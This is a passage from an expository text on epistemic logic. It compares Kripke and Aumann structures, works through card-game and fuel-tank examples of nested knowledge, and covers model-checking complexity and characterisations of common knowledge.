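*Negation.* The state $s$ is in $\mathrm{ev}(\neg\psi)$ exactly when it is not in $\mathrm{ev}(\psi)$. By the induction hypothesis, this happens exactly when $\psi$ is not true at $s$, that is, when $\neg\psi$ is true at $s$.

*Conjunction.* By the induction hypothesis, the state $s$ is in $\mathrm{ev}(\psi)\cap\mathrm{ev}(\chi)$ exactly when $\psi$ and $\chi$ are both true at $s$.

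*Knowledge.* Each line below is equivalent to the next.

1. $s$ is in $\mathrm{ev}(K_i\psi)$.
2. $s$ is in $\mathsf K_i(\mathrm{ev}(\psi))$, by the definition of $\mathrm{ev}$.
3. $I_i(s)\subseteq\mathrm{ev}(\psi)$, by the definition of $\mathsf K_i$.
4. Every $t$ with $s\sim_i t$ is in $\mathrm{ev}(\psi)$, because $I_i(s)$ consists of exactly these states.
5. $M,t\models\psi$ for every $t$ with $s\sim_i t$, by the induction hypothesis.
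6. $M,s\models K_i\psi$, by the truth clause for knowledge.

Line 5 uses the hypothesis at every state in the cell, so proving the claim for $s$ alone would not be enough. The argument never uses symmetry or transitivity, and the same six lines work for any relation if $I_i(s)$ is the set of states to which the relation links $s$. We need an equivalence relation only to guarantee that these sets form a partition. Parikh and Pacuit (2004), in *On the Interaction between Computer Science and Economics*, begin with an arbitrary function from states to sets of states and add the conditions for knowledge afterwards.

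### The card game by both methods

In the three-card game, the sentence "player 1 knows that player 2 does not know that player 1 holds $A$" is written $K_1\neg K_2\,1A$, where $1A$ means "player 1 holds $A$". Suppose the deal is $AB$.

Using the truth clauses, we check $\neg K_2\,1A$ at both deals that player 1 considers possible, $AB$ and $AC$. At $AB$, player 2 holds $B$ and considers $CB$ possible, where player 1 holds $C$. At $AC$, player 2 holds $C$ and considers $BC$ possible, where player 1 holds $B$. So player 2 does not know $1A$ at either deal, and the whole sentence is true at $AB$.

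With events, we start from $\mathrm{ev}(1A)=\{AB,AC\}$. None of player 2's cells, $\{BA,CA\}$, $\{AB,CB\}$ and $\{AC,BC\}$, fits inside it, and the rest follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ev}(K_2\,1A)&=\varnothing\\
\mathrm{ev}(\neg K_2\,1A)&=S\\
\mathrm{ev}(K_1\neg K_2\,1A)&=\mathsf K_1(S)=S.
\end{aligned}$$

To check whether the full sentence is true, the first method works inward from the outermost $K$ and gives the answer at one deal, while the second works outward from the innermost sentence and gives the answer at all six. Here the second method also shows that the full sentence is true at every deal, even when player 1 does not hold $A$.

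### From an Aumann structure to a Kripke structure

In the other direction, each partition gives an equivalence relation, with $s\sim_i t$ when $s$ and $t$ share a cell. But an Aumann structure doesn't specify which facts hold at which states, so the modeller must supply a valuation. Fagin and colleagues remark that this is usually easy, because the events of interest already have names, such as "Alice wins the game" or "the deal is struck", and it is clear which states each one holds at.

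The partitions do not determine the valuation. The weather example has three states and one basic sentence, so there are $2^3=8$ possible valuations, and eight different Kripke structures give the same Aumann structure. If we change the valuation to $V(p)=\{s,t\}$, agent 1 knows $p$ at $s$, although the partitions have not changed. The Aumann structure alone determines whether he knows the event $\{s,t\}$, but whether he knows $p$ also depends on the valuation.

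Economists often give the same information in another form. Parikh and Pacuit distinguish states of the world from *states of nature*, which describe everything that does not depend on the players' uncertainty, and assign a state of nature to each state of the world. The weather example has two states of nature, sunny and not sunny, and both $s$ and $u$ are assigned sunny. This assignment serves as a valuation for basic sentences about nature.

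For fixed agents, states and basic sentences, Kripke structures with equivalence relations correspond one-to-one with pairs consisting of an Aumann structure and a valuation. This is because equivalence relations and partitions convert into each other without loss, and the valuation stays the same. By the proposition, a Kripke structure and its matching pair agree on every sentence at every state. An Aumann structure by itself corresponds to a Kripke structure without the valuation, which logicians call a *frame*.

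*Why Bother With Syntax?* (Halpern, 2018) defines a Kripke structure as an Aumann structure with a valuation added, so the translation follows from the definition. Kripke structures in general do not translate this way. *On the Logic of Common Belief and Common Knowledge* (Lismont and Mongin, 1994) describes the partition model as the special case in which all the relations are equivalence relations. For example, a Kripke structure can model the smoke-alarm listener who concludes nothing from silence, but an Aumann structure cannot.

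### Events without sentences

The two structures agree on every sentence, but the event approach can also refer to sets of states that no sentence describes. An event is *definable* if it is $\mathrm{ev}(\varphi)$ for some sentence $\varphi$. Halpern points out that even a finite structure can have events that are not definable.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and neither of two agents has seen which way up it is. There are two states, $h$ for heads and $t$ for tails, and each agent has the single cell $\{h,t\}$. The only basic sentence, "there is a coin under the cup", is true at both states. Every sentence built from it is then true at both states or at neither. Negation and conjunction preserve this property, and so does $K_i$, because $h$ and $t$ are in the same cell and the truth clause therefore checks the same states for both. Hence no sentence defines the event $\{h\}$. It is still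 an event in the Aumann structure, where $\mathsf K_1(\{h\})=\varnothing$, so agent 1 does not know at either state that the coin shows heads. The language can express this only if we add "the coin shows heads" as a basic sentence.

In a finite structure, undefinable events can arise only from states that agree on every sentence. If no two states do, then for each state $s$ and each other state $t$, some sentence is true at $s$ and false at $t$. The conjunction of these sentences over all $t$ defines $\{s\}$, and disjunctions of such conjunctions define the other nonempty events. Any contradiction defines the empty event. In the weather example, $p\wedge\neg K_1p$ defines $\{s\}$, $\neg p$ defines $\{t\}$ and $K_1p$ defines $\{u\}$, so all eight events are definable with a single basic sentence.

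Two states can agree on every sentence without sharing a cell, as corresponding states do when a structure consists of two separate copies of a smaller one. Logicians test for this with a *bisimulation*. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues, 2020) defines a bisimulation as a relation between the states of two structures that satisfies three conditions. First, linked states agree on the basic sentences. Second, if $s$ and $s'$ are linked and an agent confuses $s$ with $t$, then that agent confuses $s'$ with some $t'$ linked to $t$. Third, the second condition also holds with the two structures exchanged. Another induction proves that linked states agree on every sentence.

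In an infinite structure, as we saw, most events correspond to no sentence. Events also allow infinite operations, such as intersecting infinitely many events. Suppose an agent can measure a number to any finite precision but never exactly. The states are the real numbers, and she knows an event at $x$ if it contains an open interval around $x$. Truth, monotonicity, positive introspection and the intersection rule for two events all hold. At 0 she knows, for each positive whole number $n$, that the number is within $1/n$ of 0. The intersection of these events is $\{0\}$, which contains no open interval, so she does not know that the number is 0.

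This cannot happen to an agent with a partition, because a cell that lies inside each of infinitely many events also lies inside their intersection. The measuring agent has no partition because she lacks negative introspection. At 0 she does not know that the number differs from 0, and she does not know that she does not know it. She violates the rule that an agent who knows each of infinitely many events also knows their intersection. No sentence can state this rule, since a sentence joins only finitely many parts. Parikh and Pacuit give it as a difference between S4 and S5 that sentences cannot express.

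### Is the language worth having?

Economists have straightforward reasons for working with events alone. Writing sentences is extra work if we only turn them into events, and Halpern grants that doing so often has no advantage. Probability theory also already applies to events. Finally, set theory permits the infinite intersections that common knowledge seems to require, whereas a logician with finite sentences has to add a special operator and find rules for it.

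Proofs are often shorter too. The intersection rule for knowledge took one line to prove with cells, and Halpern says deriving it from the axioms of knowledge is far more laborious. In a 1999 paper he argued that logicians and computer scientists could often do without syntax, and he says he believes both arguments.

He makes three points in favour of syntax. The first is that sentences allow finer distinctions. In every Kripke structure $p$ has the same event as

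$$(p\wedge q)\vee(p\wedge\neg q),$$

so an agent who knows one knows the other. A real person may not notice that they are equivalent, and may react to them differently. The standard truth clauses ignore this difference as well, so the Kripke structures defined above do no better than Aumann structures here. But the two sentences are still different strings of symbols, and a modified definition of knowledge can treat them differently. When knowledge applies to sets there is only one set, and no change to $\mathsf K_i$ can separate the two. A language also allows for ambiguity. If two people disagree about which things are "red", the modeller can give each of them a valuation of their own.

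Second, sentences let us compare knowledge across structures. Suppose agent 1 in the weather example gets a live camera feed from San Francisco. The feed splits his cell $\{s,t\}$, so his partition becomes $\{s\},\{t\},\{u\}$, and the event that he knows it is sunny grows from $\{u\}$ to $\{s,u\}$. These two events have no special connection as sets, but the sentence $K_1p$ identifies them as the same piece of knowledge in two structures. Halpern's example is "agent 1 is rational", which may hold at different states in different structures, although we want to prove general results about it.

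One could reply that $\mathsf K_1(e)$, with $e$ as the event that it is sunny, already covers both cases. Halpern thinks game theorists who use expressions this way are writing syntax without admitting it. Balkenborg and Winter, for instance, defined an "epistemic expression" in 1997 as a function that takes each Aumann structure to an event in it, and then proved results by induction on the form of the expression. Halpern's third point is that syntax allows this kind of proof. We could prove the proposition above for infinitely many sentences at once only because each sentence is built in finitely many steps, which the induction follows.

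Lismont and Mongin, who wrote for economists, add that explicit axioms and rules make hidden assumptions easier to find. For the standard logics of knowledge, even with common knowledge included, a mechanical procedure can also decide in finitely many steps whether a sentence is a theorem. They regard the economists' own "axiomatizations" as useful clarifications of the models, but not as axiomatizations in the logician's sense, because the axioms are not stated in a formal language.

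To get these benefits, the modeller has to choose a language, and a poor choice makes simple things hard. Halpern gives the example of the economist Yossi Feinberg, who wanted to characterise when agents' probabilities could all have come from one shared starting distribution. Feinberg found an elegant answer for finite cases. The probabilities could not have come from a shared starting distribution exactly when there is a quantity whose expectation one agent judges positive and the other negative. His formal language could not express expectations, so he had to work hard to find a version that it could express. Halpern notes that a richer language would have made this easy.

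Sergei Artemov draws a more radical conclusion in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022). He objects to the habit of turning a verbal description directly into one Kripke or Aumann structure, because descriptions usually fit many. Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek, in *Structures for Epistemic Logic*, draw five different structures for the same short story, in which $p$ is true but neither of two agents knows it. In one of these, the agents could work out $p$ by pooling their information. They could not do so in a structure that has just two states, which neither agent can tell apart, though it fits the story equally well.

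An *exact model* of a description is a state at which the true sentences are precisely those that follow from the description. Artemov proves that a description has an exact model if and only if it is complete, meaning that for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation follows from the description. A description with an exact model must be complete because every sentence is either true or false at any state. For the converse, he uses a very large structure whose states are complete sets of sentences. If $p$ is the only basic sentence and there are two agents, "$p$ is common knowledge" is complete, but "both agents know $p$" is not, because it leaves open whether agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows $p$.

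Most everyday descriptions are incomplete in this sense, so Artemov proposes defining the situation by the list of sentences and accepting only what holds in every model of that list. His objection applies to both Kripke structures and Aumann structures with a valuation, since in both, choosing a state fixes the truth value of every sentence. A single structure may still be useful, but a modeller who picks one should check that the conclusion does not depend on details the story left open.

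### A geometric version

Researchers in distributed computing have developed a third form of the model. Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum (2018), in *A Simplicial Complex Model for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, draw each agent's cells as points and each state as the shape that joins the agents' cells at that state, which is an edge for two agents and a triangle for three. Two states share an agent's point when that agent cannot tell them apart. The weather example becomes a path of three edges, and the three-card game becomes a ring of six. These *simplicial models* are equivalent to Kripke structures that have equivalence relations and are both *proper* and *local*. A structure is proper if, for any two different states, some agent can tell them apart. It is local if each basic sentence concerns one agent, who always knows whether it is true. "Player 1 holds $A$" meets the condition for locality,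 but "$C$ is face down" does not, because neither player knows it when it is true.

Being proper is a mild restriction. Bjorndahl and Sink (2025), in *A Note on Proper Relational Structures*, prove that every structure is bisimilar to a proper one. Their construction needs at least two agents and preserves equivalence relations. For the two coin states, it makes two copies of each and arranges the four in a ring, where each agent cannot distinguish a state from one of its neighbours and the other agent cannot distinguish it from the other neighbour. Every sentence built with $K_1$ and $K_2$ keeps its truth value, but by pooling their information the agents can now identify the exact state. Other recent work extends the simplicial approach beyond S5. *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes* (2025) covers beliefs, which may be false, and *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026)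 proves an equivalence with a class of proper Kripke structures for belief. *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* (2025) gives a correspondence for models in which some agents are missing from some states, as when a computer in a network has crashed.

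## Computing what agents know about each other's knowledge

Since $K_2(e)$ is an event, we can apply agent 1's operator to it. The result, $K_1K_2(e)$, is the event that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows $e$. We can write $K_i$ for both the operator on events and the symbol in sentences because working with either gives the same answers.

Suppose a tank holds a whole number of litres from 1 to 6, and each of two agents reads a crude gauge. Agent 1's gauge has lines that separate 2 litres from 3 and 4 from 5. The lines on agent 2's gauge separate 1 from 2, 3 from 4 and 5 from 6. We assume for now that both agents know where the lines on both gauges are. The states are the numbers 1 to 6, and the cells are

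$$\text{Agent 1:}\quad \{1,2\},\ \{3,4\},\ \{5,6\}\qquad\qquad \text{Agent 2:}\quad \{1\},\ \{2,3\},\ \{4,5\},\ \{6\}.$$

Let $e=\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ be the event that the tank is not full.

### Working from the inside out

We compute $K_1K_2(e)$ from the innermost operator outward. Agent 2's cells $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{4,5\}$ lie inside $e$ but $\{6\}$ does not, so $K_2(e)=\{1,2,3,4,5\}$. Agent 1's cells $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ lie inside $K_2(e)$ but $\{5,6\}$ does not, so $K_1K_2(e)=\{1,2,3,4\}$.

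The other order gives a different answer. The only cells of agent 2 contained in $K_1(e)=\{1,2,3,4\}$ are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, so $K_2K_1(e)=\{1,2,3\}$.

The two answers differ when the tank holds 4 litres. Agent 1 then knows from his gauge that it holds 3 or 4 litres. In either case agent 2 would know that the tank is not full, so agent 1 knows that she knows this. Agent 2 knows from her gauge that the tank holds 4 or 5 litres. If it held 5, agent 1 could not rule out 6. So although he knows that the tank is not full, she does not know that he knows.

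We can also evaluate the Watergate sentence this way. Let agent 1 be Nixon, agent 2 be Dean, and $e$ be the event that McCord burgled O'Brien's office, with the same cells as before. The event that Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows of the burglary is

$$f=K_1K_2K_1(e)=K_1(\{1,2,3\})=\{1,2\}.$$

Dean knows $f$ only at state 1, since $K_2(f)=\{1\}$. He knows that $f$ is false at states 4, 5 and 6, since $K_2(\neg f)=K_2(\{3,4,5,6\})=\{4,5,6\}$. At states 2 and 3 he knows neither, so the Watergate sentence is true at those two states and false at the others.

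### Everyone knows that everyone knows

Let $E(e)$ be the event that everyone knows $e$, which for two agents is $K_1(e)\cap K_2(e)$. Applying $E$ again gives $E^2(e)$, the event that everyone knows that everyone knows $e$. In general, $k$ applications of $E$ to $e$ give $E^k(e)$, the event that $e$ is mutual knowledge of order $k$.

With two agents, $E^5(e)$ is the intersection of $2^5=32$ chains of five operators. A repetition such as $K_1K_1$ is the same as a single $K_1$, and a longer alternating chain implies the shorter ones that start with the same agent, so we need only the two chains in which the agents alternate throughout.

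| $k$ | Chain with $K_1$ innermost | Chain with $K_2$ innermost | $E^k(e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $K_1(e)=\{1,2,3,4\}$ | $K_2(e)=\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ | $\{1,2,3,4\}$ |
| 2 | $K_2K_1(e)=\{1,2,3\}$ | $K_1K_2(e)=\{1,2,3,4\}$ | $\{1,2,3\}$ |
| 3 | $K_1K_2K_1(e)=\{1,2\}$ | $K_2K_1K_2(e)=\{1,2,3\}$ | $\{1,2\}$ |
| 4 | $K_2K_1K_2K_1(e)=\{1\}$ | $K_1K_2K_1K_2(e)=\{1,2\}$ | $\{1\}$ |
| 5 | $K_1K_2K_1K_2K_1(e)=\varnothing$ | $K_2K_1K_2K_1K_2(e)=\{1\}$ | $\varnothing$ |

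When the tank holds only 1 litre, both agents can see that it is far from full, but the fifth layer of "everyone knows" still fails.

### Counting steps

A state $t$ is *reachable from $s$ in $k$ steps* if there are states $s=s_0,s_1,\dots,s_k=t$ such that, for each $j<k$, some agent cannot tell $s_j$ from $s_{j+1}$. The agent may differ from step to step. Consecutive states may be the same, because no agent can tell a state from itself.

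**Lemma.** For every $k\ge 1$, $E^k(e)$ holds at $s$ if and only if every state reachable from $s$ in $k$ steps lies in $e$.

Fagin and colleagues prove this by induction on $k$. For $k=1$, everyone knows $e$ at $s$ exactly when every agent's cell at $s$ lies inside $e$. The union of these cells is the set of states reachable from $s$ in one step.

Now suppose the claim holds for $k$ at every state. Each line below is equivalent to the next.

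1. $s$ is in $E^{k+1}(e)=E(E^k(e))$.
2. Every state $t$ reachable from $s$ in one step is in $E^k(e)$, by the case $k=1$.
3. For every such $t$, every state reachable from $t$ in $k$ steps is in $e$, by the induction hypothesis.
4. Every state reachable from $s$ in $k+1$ steps is in $e$.

The proof does not use symmetry or transitivity, so the lemma also holds for relations that are not equivalence relations.

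In the tank example, agent 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, agent 2 cannot tell 2 from 3, and so on alternately, so the states form a line from 1 to 6. The only state outside $e$ is 6, which is $6-s$ steps from $s$. So $E^k(e)$ holds at $s$ exactly when $6-s>k$, and each further application of $E$ removes one more state.

To evaluate a single chain of operators, we take one step for each operator, starting with the outermost. From state 4, a step within agent 1's cell and then one within agent 2's can lead to 2, 3, 4 or 5. These states are all in $e$, so $K_1K_2(e)$ holds at 4. Taking the steps in the opposite order can lead to 3, 4, 5 or 6. State 6 is not in $e$, so $K_2K_1(e)$ does not hold at 4.

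The order of two agents' knowledge operators makes no difference to any event exactly when following their partitions in either order reaches the same states from every starting state. Before Alice and Bob's interview at the coffeehouse, either order leads from any of the four states to all four, so $K_AK_B(e)$ and $K_BK_A(e)$ are both empty unless $e$ contains every state.

### States that everyone has ruled out

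When there is 1 litre in the tank, agent 1 considers states 1 and 2 possible, and agent 2 considers only state 1 possible. Neither considers state 6 possible, but it still has to be in the model. If it were deleted, $e$ would hold at every remaining state, and so would $E^k(e)$ for every $k$. $E^5(e)$ would then be true at state 1, although it is false there in the full model.

We can also use the lemma's reasoning to decide which states to leave out. The *depth* of a sentence is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. The truth of a sentence of depth $d$ at a state $s$ depends only on the states within $d$ steps of $s$. If we only need to evaluate sentences of depth four or less at state 1, we can delete state 6. For sentences of every depth, we need every state reachable from state 1 in any number of steps.

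In the three-card game, the deal farthest from $AB$ is $BA$, which is three steps away through $AC$ and $BC$, or through $CB$ and $CA$. Suppose the true deal is $AB$. Both players can rule out $BA$ by looking at their own cards, and each knows that the other can rule it out. But player 1 does not know that player 2 knows that player 1 has ruled it out. If we deleted $BA$, the model would be wrong about this third level of knowledge.

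Because the relations are symmetric, we can also retrace our steps, which gives a fact about ignorance that would be hard to see without the lemma. If $e$ is false at $s$, then for any agents $i_1,\dots,i_k$,

$$s\ \text{is in}\ K_{i_1}\cdots K_{i_k}\,\neg\, K_{i_k}\cdots K_{i_1}(e).$$

For example, if $e$ is false, agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows $e$. This is an exercise in *Completeness and Complexity*, the third chapter of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues. To prove it, suppose $e$ is false at $s$, and let $t$ be the end of any route from $s$ that follows the agents $i_1,\dots,i_k$ in order. The same steps backwards lead from $t$ to $s$, so $K_{i_k}\cdots K_{i_1}(e)$ fails at $t$. Since this is true for every such $t$, $K_{i_1}\cdots K_{i_k}\neg K_{i_k}\cdots K_{i_1}(e)$ holds at $s$. In the tank example, $K_2K_1(e)=\{1,2,3\}$, so $K_1K_2\neg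 K_2K_1(e)=K_1K_2(\{4,5,6\})=\{5,6\}$, which contains 6, the only state where $e$ is false.

### One agent and several agents

With one agent, no number of steps takes us out of the cell we started in. Layers of knowledge therefore add nothing. As equations (1) and (2) showed,

$$KK(e)=K(e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad K\neg K(e)=\neg K(e),$$

so in any chain of $K$s and negations only the innermost $K$ matters. However long the chain, the result is one of six events, namely $e$, $K(e)$, $K(\neg e)$ and their complements.

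Putting "and" or "or" between the layers makes no difference either. Consider the sentence $K(\varphi\vee K\psi)$, for example "Ann knows that either it is raining or she knows that her train is late". The part $K\psi$ is either true throughout Ann's cell or false throughout it. If it is true, then both $K(\varphi\vee K\psi)$ and $K\varphi\vee K\psi$ are true. If it is false, it contributes nothing to either sentence, and both reduce to $K\varphi$. So

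$$K(\varphi\vee K\psi)\quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad K\varphi\vee K\psi,$$

and the same argument works with $\neg K\psi$ in place of $K\psi$. Since $K$ also distributes over "and", we can move inner $K$s outwards one by one until no $K$ is inside another. Every one-agent sentence is therefore equivalent to one of depth at most 1.

With two agents there is no such limit. Let $p$ be a basic sentence whose event is $e$, and compare the tank model with a second model that has the same partitions but where $p$ is also true at state 6. Any sentence of depth four or less has the same truth value at state 1 in both models, because state 6 is five steps away. But $K_1K_2K_1K_2K_1p$ is false at state 1 in the tank model and true there in the second, so it is not equivalent to any sentence of depth four or less. We can show the same for any depth by making the line of states longer.

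In an infinite model, applying $E$ repeatedly can shrink an event forever. Suppose the tank has no upper limit and may be empty, so the states are $0,1,2,\dots$. Let agent 1's cells be $\{0,1\},\{2,3\},\dots$ and agent 2's be $\{0\},\{1,2\},\{3,4\},\dots$. If $e$ is the event that the tank is not empty, then $E^k(e)$ is the event that it holds more than $k$ litres, so each application of $E$ removes one more state. In a finite model the shrinking must stop, because each application either removes at least one state or leaves the event unchanged for good.

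### An algorithm for any finite model

The inside-out method works for any sentence over a finite model. Deciding whether a sentence is true at a given state of a given model is called *model checking*. *Completeness and Complexity* gives the following algorithm, which labels each state with the parts of the sentence that are true there.

1. List all the parts of the sentence from shortest to longest, ending with the sentence itself.
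2. For a basic sentence, read the labels from the valuation.
3. For $\neg\psi$ or $\psi\wedge\chi$, work out the label at each state from the labels of the shorter parts.
4. For $K_i\psi$, label a state if every state in agent $i$'s cell there already has the label $\psi$.

The final set of labels shows every state at which the sentence is true.

To measure the cost, let $\|M\|$ be the number of states plus the number of pairs in all the agents' relations, and let $|\varphi|$ be the number of symbols in the sentence. A sentence has at most $|\varphi|$ parts, and each part takes time proportional to at most $\|M\|$. The total time is therefore

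$$O(\|M\|\times|\varphi|),$$

meaning at most some fixed multiple of that product. The tank model has 6 states, 12 pairs for agent 1 and 10 for agent 2, so $\|M\|=28$. The sentence $K_1K_2K_1K_2K_1p$ has six parts, so the work is a small multiple of $28\times 6=168$ steps. If the computer stores a list of cells instead of a list of pairs, it can check each cell once per part, which takes about six steps for each $K$.

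The algorithm is fast because it stores the labels. If we started from the outermost operator and checked each route separately, we would have to check $10^5=100{,}000$ routes for a chain of five operators with ten states in every cell, even in a model with a hundred states. Labelling visits each state once for each part of the sentence.

The time bound assumes that looking up basic facts and cells is fast. In a model of chess, for example, $p$ might mean "White can win from this position", and checking $p$ could take longer than the rest of the algorithm. The algorithm also cannot handle infinite models in general, because they may have no finite description. Model checking still takes polynomial time when the language includes operators for common knowledge and distributed knowledge, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

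Checking whether agents know *how* to do something appears to be harder than checking whether they know *that* something is true. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is $\Delta^p_2$-Complete* (2026) studies a logic of what a group knows how to achieve together. Model checking for this logic is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of a procedure that answers NP questions, which we discuss next.

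### Truth in one model and truth in all models

Checking whether a sentence is *valid*, meaning true at every state of every model, is much harder. This question arises when we have a description instead of a model. If the sentence $\varphi$ contains all of a database's information, then the conclusion $\psi$ follows when $\varphi\Rightarrow\psi$ is valid. The same kind of question arises if we take Artemov's advice and accept only what holds in every model of a description.

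A sentence is *satisfiable* if it is true at some state of some model, so a sentence is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Researchers usually state the results in terms of satisfiability, using three complexity classes. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory (however long that takes), and in EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in exponential time. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces efficiently to it.

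| Language | Is the sentence true at this state of this finite model? | Is it satisfiable in some model? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |

According to *Completeness and Complexity*, Richard Ladner proved the one-agent result in 1977, and Halpern and Moses proved the results for several agents in 1992. Adding distributed knowledge to the language does not change the satisfiability results.

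The one-agent case is the easiest because a satisfiable sentence always has a small model. Suppose that $\varphi$ is true at $s$. We first delete every state outside the agent's cell at $s$, since those states don't affect whether $\varphi$ is true at $s$. Then, for each part $K\psi$ of $\varphi$ that is false at $s$, we choose one state in the cell where $\psi$ is false. We keep only $s$ and the chosen states. Every part of $\varphi$ keeps its truth value at these states. If $K\psi$ was true, $\psi$ is still true at all of them, and if it was false, we kept a counterexample. The model now has at most $|\varphi|$ states, so the labelling algorithm can check a proposed model in polynomial time. Satisfiability is already NP-complete for propositional logic, which has no knowledge operators, so adding one agent's knowledge does not move the problem into a harder class.

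With two agents, a state chosen as a counterexample for agent 1 may need its own counterexamples for agent 2, in a cell of agent 2's that the other states chosen for agent 1 do not share. These choices form a tree that may require exponentially many states. But the depth of the sentence limits the depth of the tree, so a computer can explore one branch at a time and reuse the same memory. Common knowledge removes this limit, because a single operator can refer to states any number of steps away.

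Few researchers expect to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, and EXPTIME-complete problems provably have none. Both claims concern the worst case, so a program may still handle many sentences quickly.

### When the model is too large to write out

Polynomial time is little help if the model is enormous. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts already give $2^{20}$ states, more than a million. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) examines a more compact description, which lists the facts, gives a rule for which combinations are possible, and specifies the facts each agent can observe. An agent cannot distinguish two states if they agree on everything that agent observes.

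Behnke and colleagues prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete for these descriptions. The problem is this hard because knowledge operators can act as quantifiers. Suppose agent 1 observes every fact except $x$, and agent 2 every fact except $y$. Then $K_1$ means "for both values of $x$" and $\neg K_2\neg$ means "for some value of $y$", so $K_1\neg K_2\neg\beta$ is true exactly when every value of $x$ has a value of $y$ that makes $\beta$ true. Longer claims of this kind become longer chains of knowledge operators with more agents, and deciding whether such claims are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

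This does not contradict the polynomial-time result, because the input is now much shorter than a full list of states. Their algorithm saves memory by going through the possible states one at a time instead of storing the full list, but it can take exponential time. The model checker SMCDEL instead stores sets of states as compressed diagrams, which works well in practice but may need exponential memory.

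Models also become large when agents remember the past. Suppose an observer remembers everything she has seen and how many steps have passed, so that her cells group whole histories. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the example of a machine that may have an error the observer cannot see. Without an error, the machine emits the signal $p$ at every step. In one version, it emits $p$ during the error and once more afterwards, then $r$ forever, so the observer knows about the error two steps after it happens. In another version, it emits $p$ forever even after an error. Histories with and without the error then stay in the same cell, and she never learns whether it occurred.

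Once sentences can refer to time, nested statements about one agent's knowledge can no longer always be reduced to a single layer. For example, the observer may know that she will know tomorrow whether there has been an error, even if she does not know today. But switching between agents still makes model checking much harder. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, describe earlier results for sentences about the present and future. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if each knowledge operator nested inside another belongs to the same agent as the outer one. If different agents' operators may be nested freely, it is *nonelementary*, which means no fixed tower of exponentials, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds the time required.

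Bollig and colleagues then add sentences about the past, such as "the observer knows that an error has occurred", and still allow only one agent in each chain. The problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete even for a single agent and a single knowledge operator, so solving it can require exponential memory. The algorithm must now track more than the machine's possible current states, because two histories that look the same to the observer can end in the same state but differ on whether an error occurred.

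## Common knowledge and distributed knowledge

In the six-state tank, each further "everyone knows" removed a state from the event that the tank is not full, until nothing was left. An event is common knowledge at the states that survive however many times we apply $E$:

$$C(e)=E(e)\cap E^2(e)\cap E^3(e)\cap\dots=\bigcap_{k\ge 1}E^k(e).$$

Applying this definition directly would mean checking infinitely many events. We can replace them with a single check in three ways, each of which needs one new notion.

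A state $t$ is *reachable* from $s$ if finitely many steps lead from $s$ to $t$, where each step stays inside some agent's cell.

A partition P is *coarser* than a partition Q, and Q is *finer* than P, if every cell of P is a union of cells of Q. Every partition is therefore both coarser and finer than itself. The *meet* of the agents' partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than all of them.

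An event $f$ is *self-evident* if everyone knows it whenever it holds, that is, if $f\subseteq E(f)$. Since nobody knows anything false, it follows that $f=E(f)$. Each agent has a family of events that she knows whenever they hold, and the self-evident events are those in every agent's family.

**Theorem.** For any event $e$ and state $s$, the following are equivalent:

1. $e$ is common knowledge at $s$.
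2. $e$ holds at every state reachable from $s$.
3. $e$ contains the cell of the meet in which $s$ lies.
4. Some self-evident event contains $s$ and lies inside $e$.

By the lemma about counting steps, $E^k(e)$ holds at $s$ exactly when $e$ holds at every state reachable from $s$ in $k$ steps. Common knowledge of $e$ requires $E^k(e)$ for every $k \geq 1$, so it holds at $s$ exactly when $e$ holds at every state reachable from $s$.

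*Reachability and the meet.* Let $R(s)$ be the set of states reachable from $s$. Reachability is an equivalence relation, because every state reaches itself, we can retrace any route, and we can join one route to the next. The sets $R(s)$ therefore form a partition. It is coarser than each agent's, since all the states in an agent's cell are one step apart. In any other partition that is coarser than every agent's, each step stays inside one cell, because it stays inside some agent's cell. Whole routes from $s$ then stay inside the cell containing $s$, so that cell contains $R(s)$. The sets $R(s)$ therefore form the finest partition that is coarser than every agent's, which is the meet, and $R(s)$ is the cell of the meet that contains $s$.

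*From the meet to a self-evident event.* If $t$ is in $R(s)$, then every agent's cell at $t$ lies inside $R(s)$, so everyone knows $R(s)$ at $t$. Thus $R(s)$ is self-evident. If $R(s)$ also lies inside $e$, it is the event we need.

*From a self-evident event to common knowledge.* Suppose $f$ is self-evident and $f\subseteq e$. Self-evidence gives $f\subseteq E(f)$, and $E$ is monotone because each $K_i$ is, so $f\subseteq E(f)\subseteq E(e)$. Applying $E$ again gives $f\subseteq E(f)\subseteq E^2(e)$, and by induction $f\subseteq E^k(e)$ for every $k\geq 1$. Hence $f\subseteq C(e)$.

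Aumann stated the reachability and meet versions in 1976. His routes alternate strictly between two agents. Lismont and Mongin call this a minute difference, and it has no effect here because two consecutive steps inside the same agent's cell amount to one. Lismont and Mongin trace the version with self-evident events to later economists, including Monderer and Samet, who wrote of "evident knowledge" in 1989.

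We can show that an event is not common knowledge by finding one route to a state where it fails, and that it is common knowledge by finding one self-evident event. The second test also explains how people can have common knowledge without reasoning through infinitely many levels of knowledge. Lismont and Mongin cite Paul Milgrom's example of an auctioneer who calls out a price to a whole market. Whenever this happens, everyone present knows that it has happened, so it is common knowledge.

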